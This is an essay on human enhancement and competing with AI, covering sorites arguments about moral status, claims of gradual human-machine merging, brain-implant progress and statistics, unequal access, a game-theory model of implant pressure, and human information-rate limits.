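Noon is very different from midnight, even though no exact second separates day from night. The boundary is missing because "day" and "night" are vague words and the light changes gradually at twilight. Philosophers broadly agree that the sorites argument fails to show that noon and midnight are the same, but they disagree about where it goes wrong.

Timothy Williamson holds that there is a sharp line but that people cannot find it. One particular treatment, perhaps the 147th, makes the fast reader a new kind of being. The way people use the phrase "new kind of being" determines which treatment that is, but too subtly for anyone to detect. This view keeps ordinary logic intact, but accepting it means believing that people's loose use of the phrase fixes the line to within a few words a minute of reading speed.

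Kit Fine argues that a vague phrase allows many acceptable cut-offs. Suppose people could reasonably place the line anywhere between a doubling of reading speed and a fivefold gain. On every such cut-off, a woman who reads 260 words a minute is ordinary and one who reads 2,500 is not, so both statements are true. If a series of treatments takes her from the first speed to the second, one of them must take her across the line wherever it is drawn. But no single treatment does so on every cut-off, which explains why nobody can point to it. The drawback is that Fine must accept the strange-sounding claim that one of the treatments made the difference although no particular one did.

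Other philosophers say that truth comes in degrees. Suppose the statement "she is an ordinary human being" is completely true at the start, loses 1/232 of its truth (about 0.4%) with each treatment, and is completely false after 232 treatments. The claim that she is ordinary after a treatment if she was ordinary before it is then almost completely true, which is why it is so easy to accept. But the argument uses 232 such claims, and the small losses add up to a completely false conclusion. A critic may object that this replaces an implausibly exact line with implausibly exact degrees of truth.

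According to Delia Graff Fara, the argument is persuasive because people treat any two neighbours in the series alike when they compare them, and the boundary shifts so that it never falls between the two they are looking at. Peter Unger accepted reasoning of this kind and concluded that ordinary things such as stones do not exist. Even if Unger is right, the woman still reads faster than her original 250 words a minute.

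People can also choose a line when they need one. Many countries let people vote at 18, even though maturity doesn't change suddenly at that age. Similarly, a sports body could ban runners whose implants improve their times by more than a fixed amount. Although such a rule is arbitrary for cases near the line, it is sensible for cases far from it.

An arbitrary line is harder to accept when the stakes are high and the rule is absolute. McMahan gives the example of an absolute ban on torture. The mildest act that counts as torture would be wrong even to prevent a catastrophe, while a very slightly milder act might be allowed, so a trivial difference between the acts would make an enormous moral difference. A line between enhanced and unenhanced people would raise the same problem if people on one side had stronger moral protection than people on the other.

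### Would enhanced people matter more?

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan (2009) denies that enhancement could create a difference in moral status between people. A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right, and it has higher moral status than another being if it counts for more. Persons have what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* calls full moral status, which includes a very strong presumption against killing them, experimenting on them or making them suffer. Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold, which a being meets if it can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer to them in turn. Being better at these things does not make someone more of a person.

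On this view, the woman who has had 232 treatments has the same status as everyone else, and so would a woman with a tenfold gain in practical reasoning. She would be, in Buchanan's words, which both McMahan and Agar quote, "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". People already differ greatly in how well they reason, and few think that the best reasoners have a stronger right to life. Buchanan also challenges his opponents to say what a higher status would require. He admits that being unable to imagine such a status doesn't prove it impossible, but he finds the idea unconvincing until somebody explains what it would take.

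McMahan tries to draw a sharp line. He imagines "supra-persons", whose mental abilities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He argues that few people think even ordinary persons are strictly inviolable, since most would allow killing one innocent person to stop the murder of enough others. If saving about a thousand ordinary people would justify killing one, McMahan finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons would also justify it, and that it might take saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people to justify killing one supra-person.

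These numbers may not show that supra-persons have a higher status. McMahan also assumes that supra-persons have a greater capacity for well-being and live much longer, so each of them would lose more by dying. The numbers could reflect that larger loss, just as a doctor who saves a patient of 20 before a patient of 90 may be counting the years at stake without thinking that the younger patient has a higher status.

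McMahan's better argument is that gradual enhancement might produce a new difference in kind. He suspects that Buchanan is right that merely increasing existing abilities would not raise anyone's status. But he points out that self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons seem to have emerged from gradual improvements in abilities that animals already had, and further improvements might have a similar effect.

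That reply also exposes a weakness in the sorites argument about enhancement, which assumes that no small step makes a large difference. This may be false of minds. But McMahan lacks a convincing example of a new ability that would matter. He suggests that supra-persons might have a kind of free will that humans only believe they have, though he acknowledges that many philosophers think this idea is incoherent. He also imagines beings who experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. Buchanan could reply that this would make them better moral agents, but that being a better moral agent has never given anyone a higher status. McMahan concedes that his speculations prove nothing, but he thinks the view that humans are already at the top level is "too congenial to be true".

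Thomas Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also argues that Buchanan's case fails. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, borrows Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds, which shows where Buchanan's case is vulnerable. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement in the relevant abilities affects moral status, whereas beyond a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. All existing people fall within a fairly narrow range of ability, so their equal status is consistent with either kind of threshold. We therefore cannot infer from it whether beings far outside that range would have the same status.

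Nicholas Agar explains weak thresholds with the example of a language school. A placement test sorts students into beginner, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the same class vary a good deal, but a large enough improvement moves a student up to the next class.

Agar infers that a higher class of moral status probably exists from the classes people already recognise. Rocks have no moral status that matters, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more. He argues that practical reasoning, like mathematics, can improve without limit, so it would be surprising if no further class existed above the human range. In reply to Buchanan's challenge, he says that a being without a mental ability cannot properly understand what that ability involves. People who cannot follow Gödel's proof can report its conclusion but not reproduce its steps, so they would have to rely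 on those who can. Agar thinks people should likewise defer to sincere and much cleverer beings about moral status.

Agar calls his induction moderately strong, but it rests on only three cases. Each rise in status on his list also comes with a new kind of ability, first the capacity to feel and then the capacity to reason and answer for one's actions. The pattern therefore supports a fourth level only if there is another new ability to gain, which McMahan could not establish. Deferring to post-persons, Agar's name for beings with the higher status, is also difficult to justify, because a cleverer being that judged itself to matter more would be judging in its own favour, and sincerity would not remove that bias. McMahan's suspicion of conclusions that suit those who reach them applies to post-persons as much as to people.

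Agar thinks creating post-persons would be wrong even if they treated everyone exactly as morality required. They might be entitled to experiment on ordinary people to find treatments for their own diseases, as medical researchers now experiment on monkeys, and ordinary people would be the last to benefit. Douglas suggested to him that a small difference in status might matter only in extreme emergencies. Agar replied that the gaps in status people already recognise are large. He again used the example of a language school, where intermediate and introductory classes teach very different things even though the weakest student in one may barely differ from the strongest student in the other. But a student placed in the wrong class can ask to move, while a person who just missed the higher threshold could lose her protection against lethal experiments. This makes it hard to accept a moral rule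 that attaches such drastic consequences to a blurred threshold.

Douglas accepts that status-raising enhancements might leave ordinary people with less immunity from permissible harm. He argues that they need not make the overall distribution of that immunity worse, since other beings would gain some, but the people who lost it would still be worse off in that respect. Gray (2020) argues instead that radically enhanced beings would have a lower moral status than we do.

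Buchanan has the stronger argument about any enhancement that makes people read, remember or calculate faster. Enhanced people would have greater abilities, but they would still hold others to account and answer to them, as everyone else does. His opponents have shown that beings with some ability that humans lack altogether could conceivably have a higher moral status. But even an extreme enhancement is not in itself a reason to think someone matters more. *Weak transhumanism* gives the example of a person who can run at 100 miles an hour.

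### Small steps and competing with AI

Even if every reply to the sorites argument failed and there were no difference in kind between the slowest reader and the fastest, an AI system that read a thousand times faster than the slowest reader would still read about a hundred times faster than the woman with 232 treatments. If each treatment made her 1% faster, she would need 695 in all to match it. At one a year, that would take 695 years, assuming the system got no faster in the meantime.

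The argument also depends on the treatments being available. In theory, a series of small steps can connect an ordinary person to an extraordinary one, but technology may not be able to provide those steps, and a living brain might not tolerate more than a few of them. Differences too small to mark a new kind of being can still decide a competition. A sprinter who is 1% faster than her rival wins a 100-metre race by about a metre.

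## Would people change gradually and together?

A path of small steps from ordinary people to very different ones may exist in principle. Even so, people might not follow it, or might follow it at different speeds.

In *Homo Deus*, Harari expects people to change without ever deciding to. They make countless ordinary choices for health, pleasure or convenience, such as letting a phone make one more decision for them or trying a better antidepressant. Eventually, he expects, their descendants will look back and realise that they are no longer the same kind of animal as the people who wrote the Bible and laughed at Charlie Chaplin.

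Harari argues that upgrades begin as cures. Surgeons developed modern plastic surgery to repair the faces of wounded soldiers, and later surgeons sold it to healthy people who wanted better noses. He expects genetic changes to babies to follow the same path. Doctors would begin by correcting a gene that causes a fatal disease and move on to less serious conditions, and parents would then ask for children with above-average memories. This partly answers Hanson's complaint that Harari gives no argument for a step-by-step merger, because it explains why people might accept each new upgrade. It doesn't explain why engineers would be able to offer one.

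Medicine may also run out of major diseases to cure before it starts enhancing people. Michael Shermer, in The American Scholar's *More Than Human*, likened Harari's view of health to "protopia", the writer Kevin Kelly's name for a world that gets slightly better every day. Shermer thought such progress was well worth having but did not expect it to produce *Homo deus*. Harari's own estimate supports him, since it suggests that curing cancer, diabetes and every other major disease would let most people live into their nineties. Living longer than that would take medicine that slows ageing itself.

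### Has merging already begun?

When Altman wrote *The Merge* in 2017, most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merging of humans and machines between 2025 and 2075. He thought it had started a few years earlier, because phones already controlled what people did, feeds determined how they felt and search engines determined what they thought. People, in turn, kept improving the algorithms that influenced them. He suggested that people had stopped talking about "the singularity" partly because the word implies a single moment, whereas the merge looked gradual and therefore hard to notice.

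Alex Hudson, replying on his own website, was fairly sure that the merge had not begun. He did not count using a technology, or deferring to it, as merging. A laser measures a gap better than a tape does, and plenty of adults trust a calculator with sums they could not do by hand, but these are just tools. If tool use were enough, he wrote, the merge would already have started in crows. He also thought that many of the social ills people blame on feeds had been building for a long time, and that television had contributed to them.

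Altman could answer that a feed, unlike a laser, is designed to change what its user wants. That difference is real, but it makes a feed a poor example of merging. A feed that keeps its user scrolling to sell advertisements serves different aims from the user's, so the two hardly act as one system. Altman also says that he became extremely addicted to the internet, lost much of his attention span and was angry and unhappy more often, so if this was the start of a merger, it had made him less capable.

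Hudson proposed watching for a different sign, technical progress with no human in the loop, such as new materials, software that gets more out of existing hardware, and machines that devise their own manufacturing methods. AI has moved a long way in that direction since he wrote, as OpenAI's research agents show. But this kind of progress shows that machines need people less, which is almost the opposite of merging. Hudson himself noted that Altman's merge assumes the machines will want to bring people with them.

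Constant use of phones and chatbots has changed how people live, and it may be the start of a closer connection with machines. The evidence so far suggests that it only augments people's abilities, and for some users it doesn't do even that. Altman seems to want more than phones can offer. He now has a brain-interface company, Merge Labs, which is working with ultrasound, according to the personal newsletter *Brain-Computer Interface* (brain2mind, 2026).

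### How far people have got

Between 1998 and 2023, 21 research groups around the world implanted brain-computer interfaces in 67 people. Neuralink implanted its first patient in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) reports that it had more than 30 by November 2026. That makes about 100 people, not counting other companies' recent patients. Even if the true total were several times larger, fewer than one person in ten million would have such an implant.

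Neuralink has grown more slowly than it planned. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a tracker run by fans, compares the number of implants with plans that the company had shown investors by 2023. Neuralink planned 11 implants in 2024 and performed 3, then planned 27 in 2025 and performed 16. The same plans called for 117 people to have implants by the end of 2026.

Regulators are beginning to allow brain-computer interfaces outside the laboratory. In March 2026 China's medical regulator approved NEO, made by the Shanghai company Neuracle. Platt (2026), in *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race*, calls it the world's first invasive interface for movement that doctors can use routinely outside a trial. Within 48 hours the national health insurer had given it a billing code. Paradromics, a rival manufacturer, cautions in *China's Recent Developments and What They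 Mean for the U.S* (2026) that the news is less dramatic than the headlines suggest. NEO is for people with spinal cord injuries, and its electrodes lie outside the membrane that covers the brain. In the United States, Silverman reports that Neuralink says it has permission for a "pivotal" trial, the late stage that could support an application to sell the device. Neuralink does not yet have permission to sell the device.

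Almost everyone with one of these implants is paralysed or has lost the ability to speak. The known exception is Phil Kennedy, a neurologist who had invented an electrode and used it in patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. In 2014 he had surgeons put his electrodes into his own healthy brain, as Neurotech Reports describes. He paid for the operation himself out of frustration at obstacles to his research, according to Digital Trends' *Healthy neurologist pays for brain electrode implant in controversial self experiment*. He had trouble speaking for a time afterwards, and within months surgeons had to remove the electronics because the wound would not heal. He wanted to collect data, and the implant gave him no new ability. Healthy people can buy headsets that read brain signals through the skull, but sellers often make ambitious claims and face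 little regulation, according to New Humanist's *The new age of the cyborg*.

Most governments surveyed forbid the strongest form of genetic enhancement, which is starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) found relevant policies in 96 of 106 countries. Seventy-five prohibited this, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, though five of the 75 allowed exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it. In the United States, a budget provision that Congress first passed in 2015 stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui for three years after he announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and then made the practice a specific crime. These laws do not cover choosing among unedited embryos,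 which clinics in the United States can offer.

Public enthusiasm for enhancement is low, at least in the United States. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 adults about a computer chip in the brain that would let healthy people process information much faster and more accurately. Most (78%) said they would not want one, 56% thought its widespread use would be bad for society, and 13% thought it would be good. In 2016, 66% had said they would not want a similar chip. Americans are more open to embryo selection. In *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023), Meyer, Tan and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were already having IVF and could screen their embryos safely and for free. About 38% said they would probably do so to improve their child's chances of getting into a leading college, and 28% said they would probably use gene editing for that purpose.

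These figures do not fit Harari's picture of people gradually becoming enhanced through everyday choices. People have adopted phones and antidepressants that way, but a healthy person would have to decide deliberately to have brain surgery. If Harari is right, the change he describes has barely started.

### Some steps are large

People cannot try out a genome for a week and return it like a new phone, because their parents or chance settled it before they were born. An implant in the cortex requires a surgeon to open the skull. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, concludes that the evidence does not yet justify treating any type as generally safe, because patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. A copied mind is the most abrupt case, since a copy either runs or does not.

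Those who think people would change gradually can argue that a person could undergo several drastic procedures and still change modestly each time. Embryo selection is final, but the parents could have had the same child without it. Brain implants require surgery, but the gain for most recipients has been control of a cursor. Wearable devices might also provide a step between phones and implants. This argument fails for uploading unless engineers can replace a brain bit by bit, and it would fail for genome editing if doctors learned to change thousands of genes at once.

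Change can also be gradual for a population when it is abrupt for each person. If 1% of workers a year had an operation that raised their output by half, average output would rise by only half a percentage point a year. An economist looking only at the average would miss the difference between workers who had the operation and those who did not.

### Unequal access and biological castes

Harari fears that only the rich will have access to enhancement. He told the Carnegie Council that kings and nobles used to imagine they were more capable than peasants, but there was no real difference in ability. He said new technologies could turn economic inequality into biological inequality for the first time and split humanity into "biological castes", and that such a gap would be almost impossible to close once it opened.

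A gap could open between enhanced and unenhanced people even if every enhanced person changed slowly. If one person in ten bought treatments that raised their abilities by 3% a year, the buyers would be about 2.4 times as capable after 30 years (1.03^30 ≈ 2.43), while everyone else would be where they started. The buyers would have passed through every level in between, but nobody would remain at those levels.

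Wealth has produced biological differences before, contrary to Harari's claim. John Komlos's *On English Pygmies and Giants* (2007) compares upper-class boys at the military college at Sandhurst with poor London boys whom a charity was sending to sea. In the early nineteenth century, the Sandhurst boys were about 22 centimetres taller at age 16. That gap has almost disappeared because poor children now eat better and are ill less often.

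Costly medical technologies have spread at very different speeds. In 2000 the drug combinations that control HIV cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, and fewer than a million people were taking them. The Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version for $350 in 2001, governments and donors paid for treatment in poor countries, and by the end of 2023 about 30 million people were on treatment. Cochlear implants, which restore a form of hearing, spread much more slowly. American regulators approved the first in 1984, and surgeons worldwide took until about 2022 to fit a million, mostly in richer countries. A factory can copy a pill cheaply, but every implant needs a surgeon and years of follow-up.

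Brain implants will probably spread more like cochlear implants than like HIV drugs. Embryo selection depends on IVF, whose use varies with public funding. In Denmark, which pays for much of the treatment, about one child in ten is now born after assisted reproduction. In the United States, where many patients pay for it themselves, IVF accounts for about one birth in forty.

Harari gives two reasons for doubting that upgrades would eventually reach everyone, as medicine is said to. One is that healing has a natural end point. Someone vaccinated against measles cannot become much more immune to it, so the poor can catch up with the rich. Upgrading has no such point, and the rich could move on to a new version whenever the poor got the old one. But a delay does not by itself produce castes. If poorer people received every upgrade 15 years late, and the upgrades added 3% a year, the rich would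 always be about 56% ahead (1.03^15 ≈ 1.56). That inequality would be serious but stable, and it would shrink if the delay did.

His other reason, the fear behind his term "useless class", is stronger. The Long and Short's *Superhuman after all* quotes his warning that once algorithms replace soldiers and workers, some elites may see no point in looking after "masses of useless poor people" and prefer to upgrade a few superhumans. A gap would then last because the elites had the means and the motive to preserve it. How likely that is depends on whether ordinary people keep enough political power to demand access to upgrades, and on how AI affects the value of their work.

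### The pace of AI

The most direct objection to gradual change is that it may be too slow to help. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks between March and October 2026. Over roughly the same months, Neuralink added about a dozen patients, none of whom gained any research ability they had lacked before their illness or injury.

One answer is Altman's idea of co-evolution. Each new AI model immediately improves what its users can do, without surgery or waiting for a child to grow up. In that sense, people are already keeping pace with AI. But this is augmentation, and it works fastest where it changes people least. If an accountant's results improve because her software did, her employer may wonder what she adds.

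A more ambitious answer is that AI will speed up the science of enhancement. It could help design better electrodes or find which genes matter. But it cannot easily shorten the wait to see whether a device is safe after ten years in a living brain, and Tu argues that no single test can establish long-term safety. The help might also arrive only after people had fallen behind, as with the computers that Harari imagines overcoming ageing.

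Gradual change could still happen, and it could be worth having for health or for its own sake. But it would let people keep up with AI only if AI progress slowed sharply or governments held that progress back for decades.

### A break at the end of a gradual path

The philosopher David Roden raises a different possibility in *Posthuman Life* (2014). He defines posthumans by their independence, rather than by extraordinary abilities as most writers do. He distinguishes the human species from the "wide human", the network of people, domestic animals, tools, languages and institutions that rely on one another. For him, a posthuman is a descendant of something in that network which technology has altered so that it can live outside the network and pursue its own ends. He calls this the disconnection thesis. The descent need not be biological, so a machine that people built could qualify. A posthuman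 also need not be cleverer than we are.

Independence can build up slowly and still end in a rupture. A colony on Mars might make a little more of its own food, medicine and spare parts every year. In its fifth year, a missed supply ship would kill the colonists, but by its hundredth they could stop answering messages from Earth and suffer no harm. Nobody could name the year it became independent, yet its dealings with Earth would have changed completely. Unlike Harari's descendants, who look back and notice that they are different, Roden's might have no reason to look back.

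Roden argues only that disconnection is possible, and he thinks people could not know in advance what disconnected beings would be like. Present-day enhancement leads away from disconnection, because a person with a brain implant relies on a surgeon, a manufacturer, a software team and an electricity supply. Tesla Mag reports that one Neuralink participant, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. If Neuralink failed, he could lose abilities that he had built his life around. Tu says doctors should record the loss of functions that participants have come to depend on as a harm.

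An AI system that could earn money, maintain its own hardware and copy itself would come closer to meeting Roden's definition than any enhanced person alive. His thesis is therefore a problem for the hope of competing with AI through enhancement. The machines might disconnect while enhanced people were still tied to the network. If enhanced people also disconnected, those who stayed behind could not count on them as allies.

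### When a free choice becomes compulsory

The polls record what people want now, when hardly anyone has an implant. People might choose differently if their rivals had one. In *Homo Deus*, Harari imagines parents who would rather not engineer their children but see their neighbours doing it, and a government that bans the practice while North Korea uses it to produce geniuses.

In a simple game, Ana and Bea are equally good accountants who want the same promotion, which is worth 10 points to whoever gets it. The price, pain and risk of an implant together take away 3 points. If both women have an implant, or neither does, each has an even chance of promotion, worth 5 points on average. If only one has an implant, she is certain to be promoted. The table gives Ana's payoff first and Bea's second.

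| | Bea declines | Bea gets the implant |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana declines** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **Ana gets the implant** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Bea declines, Ana does better with the implant (7 points against 5). If Bea gets one, Ana still does better with it (2 against 0). The same is true for Bea, so both get implants and end up with 2 points each, instead of the 5 each they would have had without them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither woman was forced, and both could truthfully say in a survey that they would prefer an office without implants.

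The result depends on the numbers. If the implant took away more than 5 points, neither woman would want it, whatever the other did. If it made each of them better at her work, and that gain was larger than the loss, both would be glad to have it, and the pressure would do no harm. The dilemma arises when an enhancement mainly helps people beat one another and its drawbacks are small enough that they still want it.

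A rule can remove the dilemma if someone enforces it. A fine of more than 2 points would make declining the better choice in every case. If inspectors caught only half of those who broke the rule, the fine would have to be more than 4. Sports bodies use tests and bans against doping for this reason, with mixed success. Enforcement is harder between countries because no higher authority can fine them. The prohibitions on heritable genome editing are national laws, and they might weaken if one powerful government decided that its rivals were gaining an advantage.

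AI changes the payoffs. If the employer plans to give the work to an AI system whatever the accountants do, there is no promotion to win, an implant only loses a woman 3 points, and neither should get one. If the employer would keep only workers with implants, Ana would need one even if she were not competing with Bea. She would then keep her job until AI overtook enhanced accountants too, and she could not get a refund for the surgery.

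Sometimes people feel pressure to adopt a technology even without a rival. When TIME asked Harari what would persuade him to buy an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, he said he would have no choice, because he would not be able to buy food or get health care without one. He was exaggerating, but the mechanism is familiar. As more customers use a device, shops and clinics stop maintaining the alternatives, and refusing it becomes harder every year.

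Pressure of either kind tends to make people change together if they can all afford to. If Ana can pay for the operation but Bea cannot, Ana gets the implant and the promotion, then uses her higher salary to pay for the next upgrade.

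## How much could a brain implant add?

If a brain implant didn't improve an accountant's work, her rival would feel no pressure to get one. So far, nearly every brain-computer interface has only turned attempted movements into commands for a computer.

### From electrode to output

Neurons signal to one another with electrical pulses, called spikes, that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode must be within roughly a tenth of a millimetre of a neuron to pick out its spikes. Surgeons usually place electrodes in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that sends commands to the muscles, because it keeps producing those commands after injury or disease has stopped them from reaching the muscles.

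Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. In 2023, surgeons placed four arrays of tiny needle-shaped electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls the muscles of speech (Zimmer 2025, New York Times). Software counts the electrical spikes at each electrode many times a second. A program called a decoder, trained to match patterns in these counts to movements, then interprets them.

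To train a decoder like this, researchers show the patient a sentence and record his neural activity as he tries to say it. Harrell's muscles no longer produce intelligible speech, but his attempts still produce recognisable neural patterns. The decoder estimates which sounds he is attempting, and a language model chooses the words that best fit both the sounds and ordinary English. The computer then displays the sentence or speaks it in a synthetic version of his voice from before his illness.

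Tesla Mag reports that Neuralink's users first control a cursor by trying to move a hand, and that after a few minutes they think only about where the cursor should go.

These devices pick up instructions that the brain has already prepared for the muscles, not thoughts in general. They also need a detailed recording to extract a short message. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, compares this to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate.

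### Why writing in is harder

A decoder can learn from examples because researchers know what the patient was trying to say. To write a thought into the brain, engineers would have to know which pattern of activity represents that thought in that particular person, and nobody knows this. Current from an electrode also spreads to the cells around its tip, so it rarely makes just one neuron fire.

Doctors put only simple signals into the nervous system. Cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) counts adaptive deep brain stimulation, which adjusts its pulses in response to signs of Parkinson's disease in the patient's brain activity, as a partial form of writing to the brain. The pulses help a faulty circuit work but don't convey information.

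Vision has been harder. The Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister noted in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that after decades of work on implants in the eye, every patient remained legally blind and the main companies had closed. A newer chip, PRIMA, has since done better. In a trial published in 2025, 26 of the 32 people who completed a year with it could read meaningfully further down an eye chart than before. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists two active trials that read signals from the brain, one for controlling devices and one for speech, but describes its artificial vision trial as "upcoming".

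Skills may be even harder to transfer. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, considers copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else's brain. The pattern would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes. Jiang expects stimulation to speed up practice rather than replace it. He leaves open whether an implant could deliver purely factual knowledge, which does not depend on a person's hands or muscles.

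### The bandwidth argument

Musk wants a faster link between the brain and computers because he thinks people communicate too slowly to keep up with AI. On this view, people have plenty of thoughts but can't type or speak them fast enough.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English carries only about one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. For example, a "u" after a "q" adds almost no information. A word averages about six characters, including the space, so ten words a minute is about one bit a second. Typing at 40 words a minute is about 4 bits a second, and speaking at 150 is about 15. An AI model that writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second produces about 450 characters, or 450 bits, each second.

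An implant that matched speech would convey words nearly four times as fast as typing, but the AI would still be 30 times faster than the implant. A healthy person can already get the same gain over typing by dictating to a computer. In 2017 Facebook announced that it wanted people to type 100 words a minute directly from the brain, which is slower than people talk. It dropped its work on a headset in 2021.

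Musk's estimate that people output less than one bit a second, averaged over a day, is about right. At 6 bits a word, someone who says 16,000 words a day conveys 96,000 bits, or 1.1 a second over 24 hours. But that average is low because people spend most of the day not talking, and a faster channel would not give them more to say.

Even someone with plenty to say may gain little from an implant. If a programmer spends ten minutes of every hour typing instructions to an AI, and the rest reading, thinking and waiting, an implant that sent her instructions instantly would cut the hour to 50 minutes. She would get at most 20% more done.

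She could also try to save time on reading. People read English at 28 to 45 bits a second, according to Zheng and Meister's table of human information rates, while the model writes 450. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that comprehension suffers when people read faster than they normally do. An implant that delivered text faster would therefore help only if it also helped her understand the text faster.

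### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister went further and argued that people are slow even without a keyboard. They estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, whatever the task.

One way to measure human output is to count how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring differences that do not matter to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes each key. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute. At five characters a word and one bit a character, that is 10 bits a second. If she has to type random letters, which carry more information per character, she slows down sharply. Her fingers can evidently move faster than that, so something else must be limiting her speed.

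People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded study it first and then move, so perception can be timed separately from movement. The cube has about 43 quintillion possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 yes-or-no questions, or 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, taking in about 11.8 bits a second, and then solved it in about 7 seconds. If slow hands were the main limit, we would expect him to spend much more time moving than looking.

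Memory contests give similar figures. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds absorbed 17.7 bits a second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes absorbed 4.9 bits a second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft reach about 10 bits a second.

The headline rate is rounded, and the rates in the table run from about 5 to 50 bits a second. The table puts speech at 39, well above the 13 that Zheng and Meister calculate for a lecture at one bit per character. The higher figure comes from a study of 17 languages that measured the information in each syllable and made less allowance for how well listeners can predict a whole sentence. All of these rates are far below those of the senses. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, more than 100 million times the headline rate.

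Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to people thinking about one thing at a time. Chess grandmasters, for example, consider possible moves one after another, although examining several at once would help them enormously. A person could think any of a thousand things in the next second but will think only one. Having so many possibilities makes people feel that their inner life is far richer than anything they can express. Zheng and Meister call this feeling "the Musk illusion", and predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, a rate a telephone can already carry.

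The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in Nature Neuroscience in 2025. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* summarises their comment as arguing that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Staying upright on a moving bus, for example, takes constant adjustments that people make without thinking. Zimmer (2024) reported that Sauerbrei found the case for the limit on conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

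That objection matters for physical work. A person operating a robot through an implant might use some of this fast, unconscious processing, and so benefit more from a high-bandwidth connection than a typist would. The objection supports Musk's argument much less, because his argument is about communicating ideas to an AI.

Angle, whose company sells high-capacity implants, accepts that behaviour runs at 10 to 50 bits a second and that more input to the senses is unlikely to speed up thought. But he says that speed is a poor measure of an implant's value. He calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints, ten positions for each and ten updates a second. A paralysed woman could use a couple of words to ask a robot to pour her beer, as Zheng and Meister suggest, but she might prefer to move the arm herself. This is a good reason to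 build better implants for patients, but it gives little reason to think that healthy people need one to compete with AI.

Every rate in the table comes from people using ordinary bodies, so Jiang points out that the brain might produce a faster stream of ideas that no experiment has detected. He doubts it, partly because brain rhythms have much the same timing in mammals whose brains differ thousands of times in size. That timing may have evolved to suit muscles, which work at similar speeds in all of them. This is suggestive, but it doesn't directly measure how fast the brain produces ideas. An implant that let someone converse much faster than people talk, and still make sense, would be strong evidence for the faster stream.

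### What implants have achieved

Nobody has come close to that. The most thorough result of 2026 comes from Harrell, whom Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, followed at home for nearly two years. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that he used his implant for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, kept a full-time job and communicated about 1.96 million words at an average of 56 a minute. When the researchers asked him to say sentences shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. In everyday use, Harrell judged 92% of the decoded sentences to be at least mostly correct.

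At 56 words a minute, Harrell would need about 583 hours to produce that many words, so he was composing sentences for only about 15% of the 3,800 hours he used the device. He also used it as a mouse, and he presumably spent many hours listening, reading and thinking. A decoder twice as fast would have saved him at most 292 hours.

The 99% accuracy is a larger advance than the speed. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review, reports speeds of 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000, both from papers published in Nature in 2023. Those systems got about one word in four wrong. The best speech implants have since become accurate enough to use at work, but not faster. Conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, according to the same review.

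Some of the remaining gap may be due to the disease, because attempting to speak is slow and tiring for a person with severe ALS. Imagined speech might avoid that effort. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) showed that a decoder could recognise imagined sentences, though with more errors than for attempted speech. Such a system must also avoid broadcasting words the user never meant to say, so the user has to choose or confirm what goes out, which also takes time.

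Neuralink reports its own results, which concern control of a computer, and Tesla Mag repeats the company's figures. Several participants reached 8 to 10 bits a second with a cursor, the range the company gives for able-bodied people using a mouse, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. Participants typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining ten finger movements, each tied to a letter. The company says it has recorded no serious harm caused by the device.

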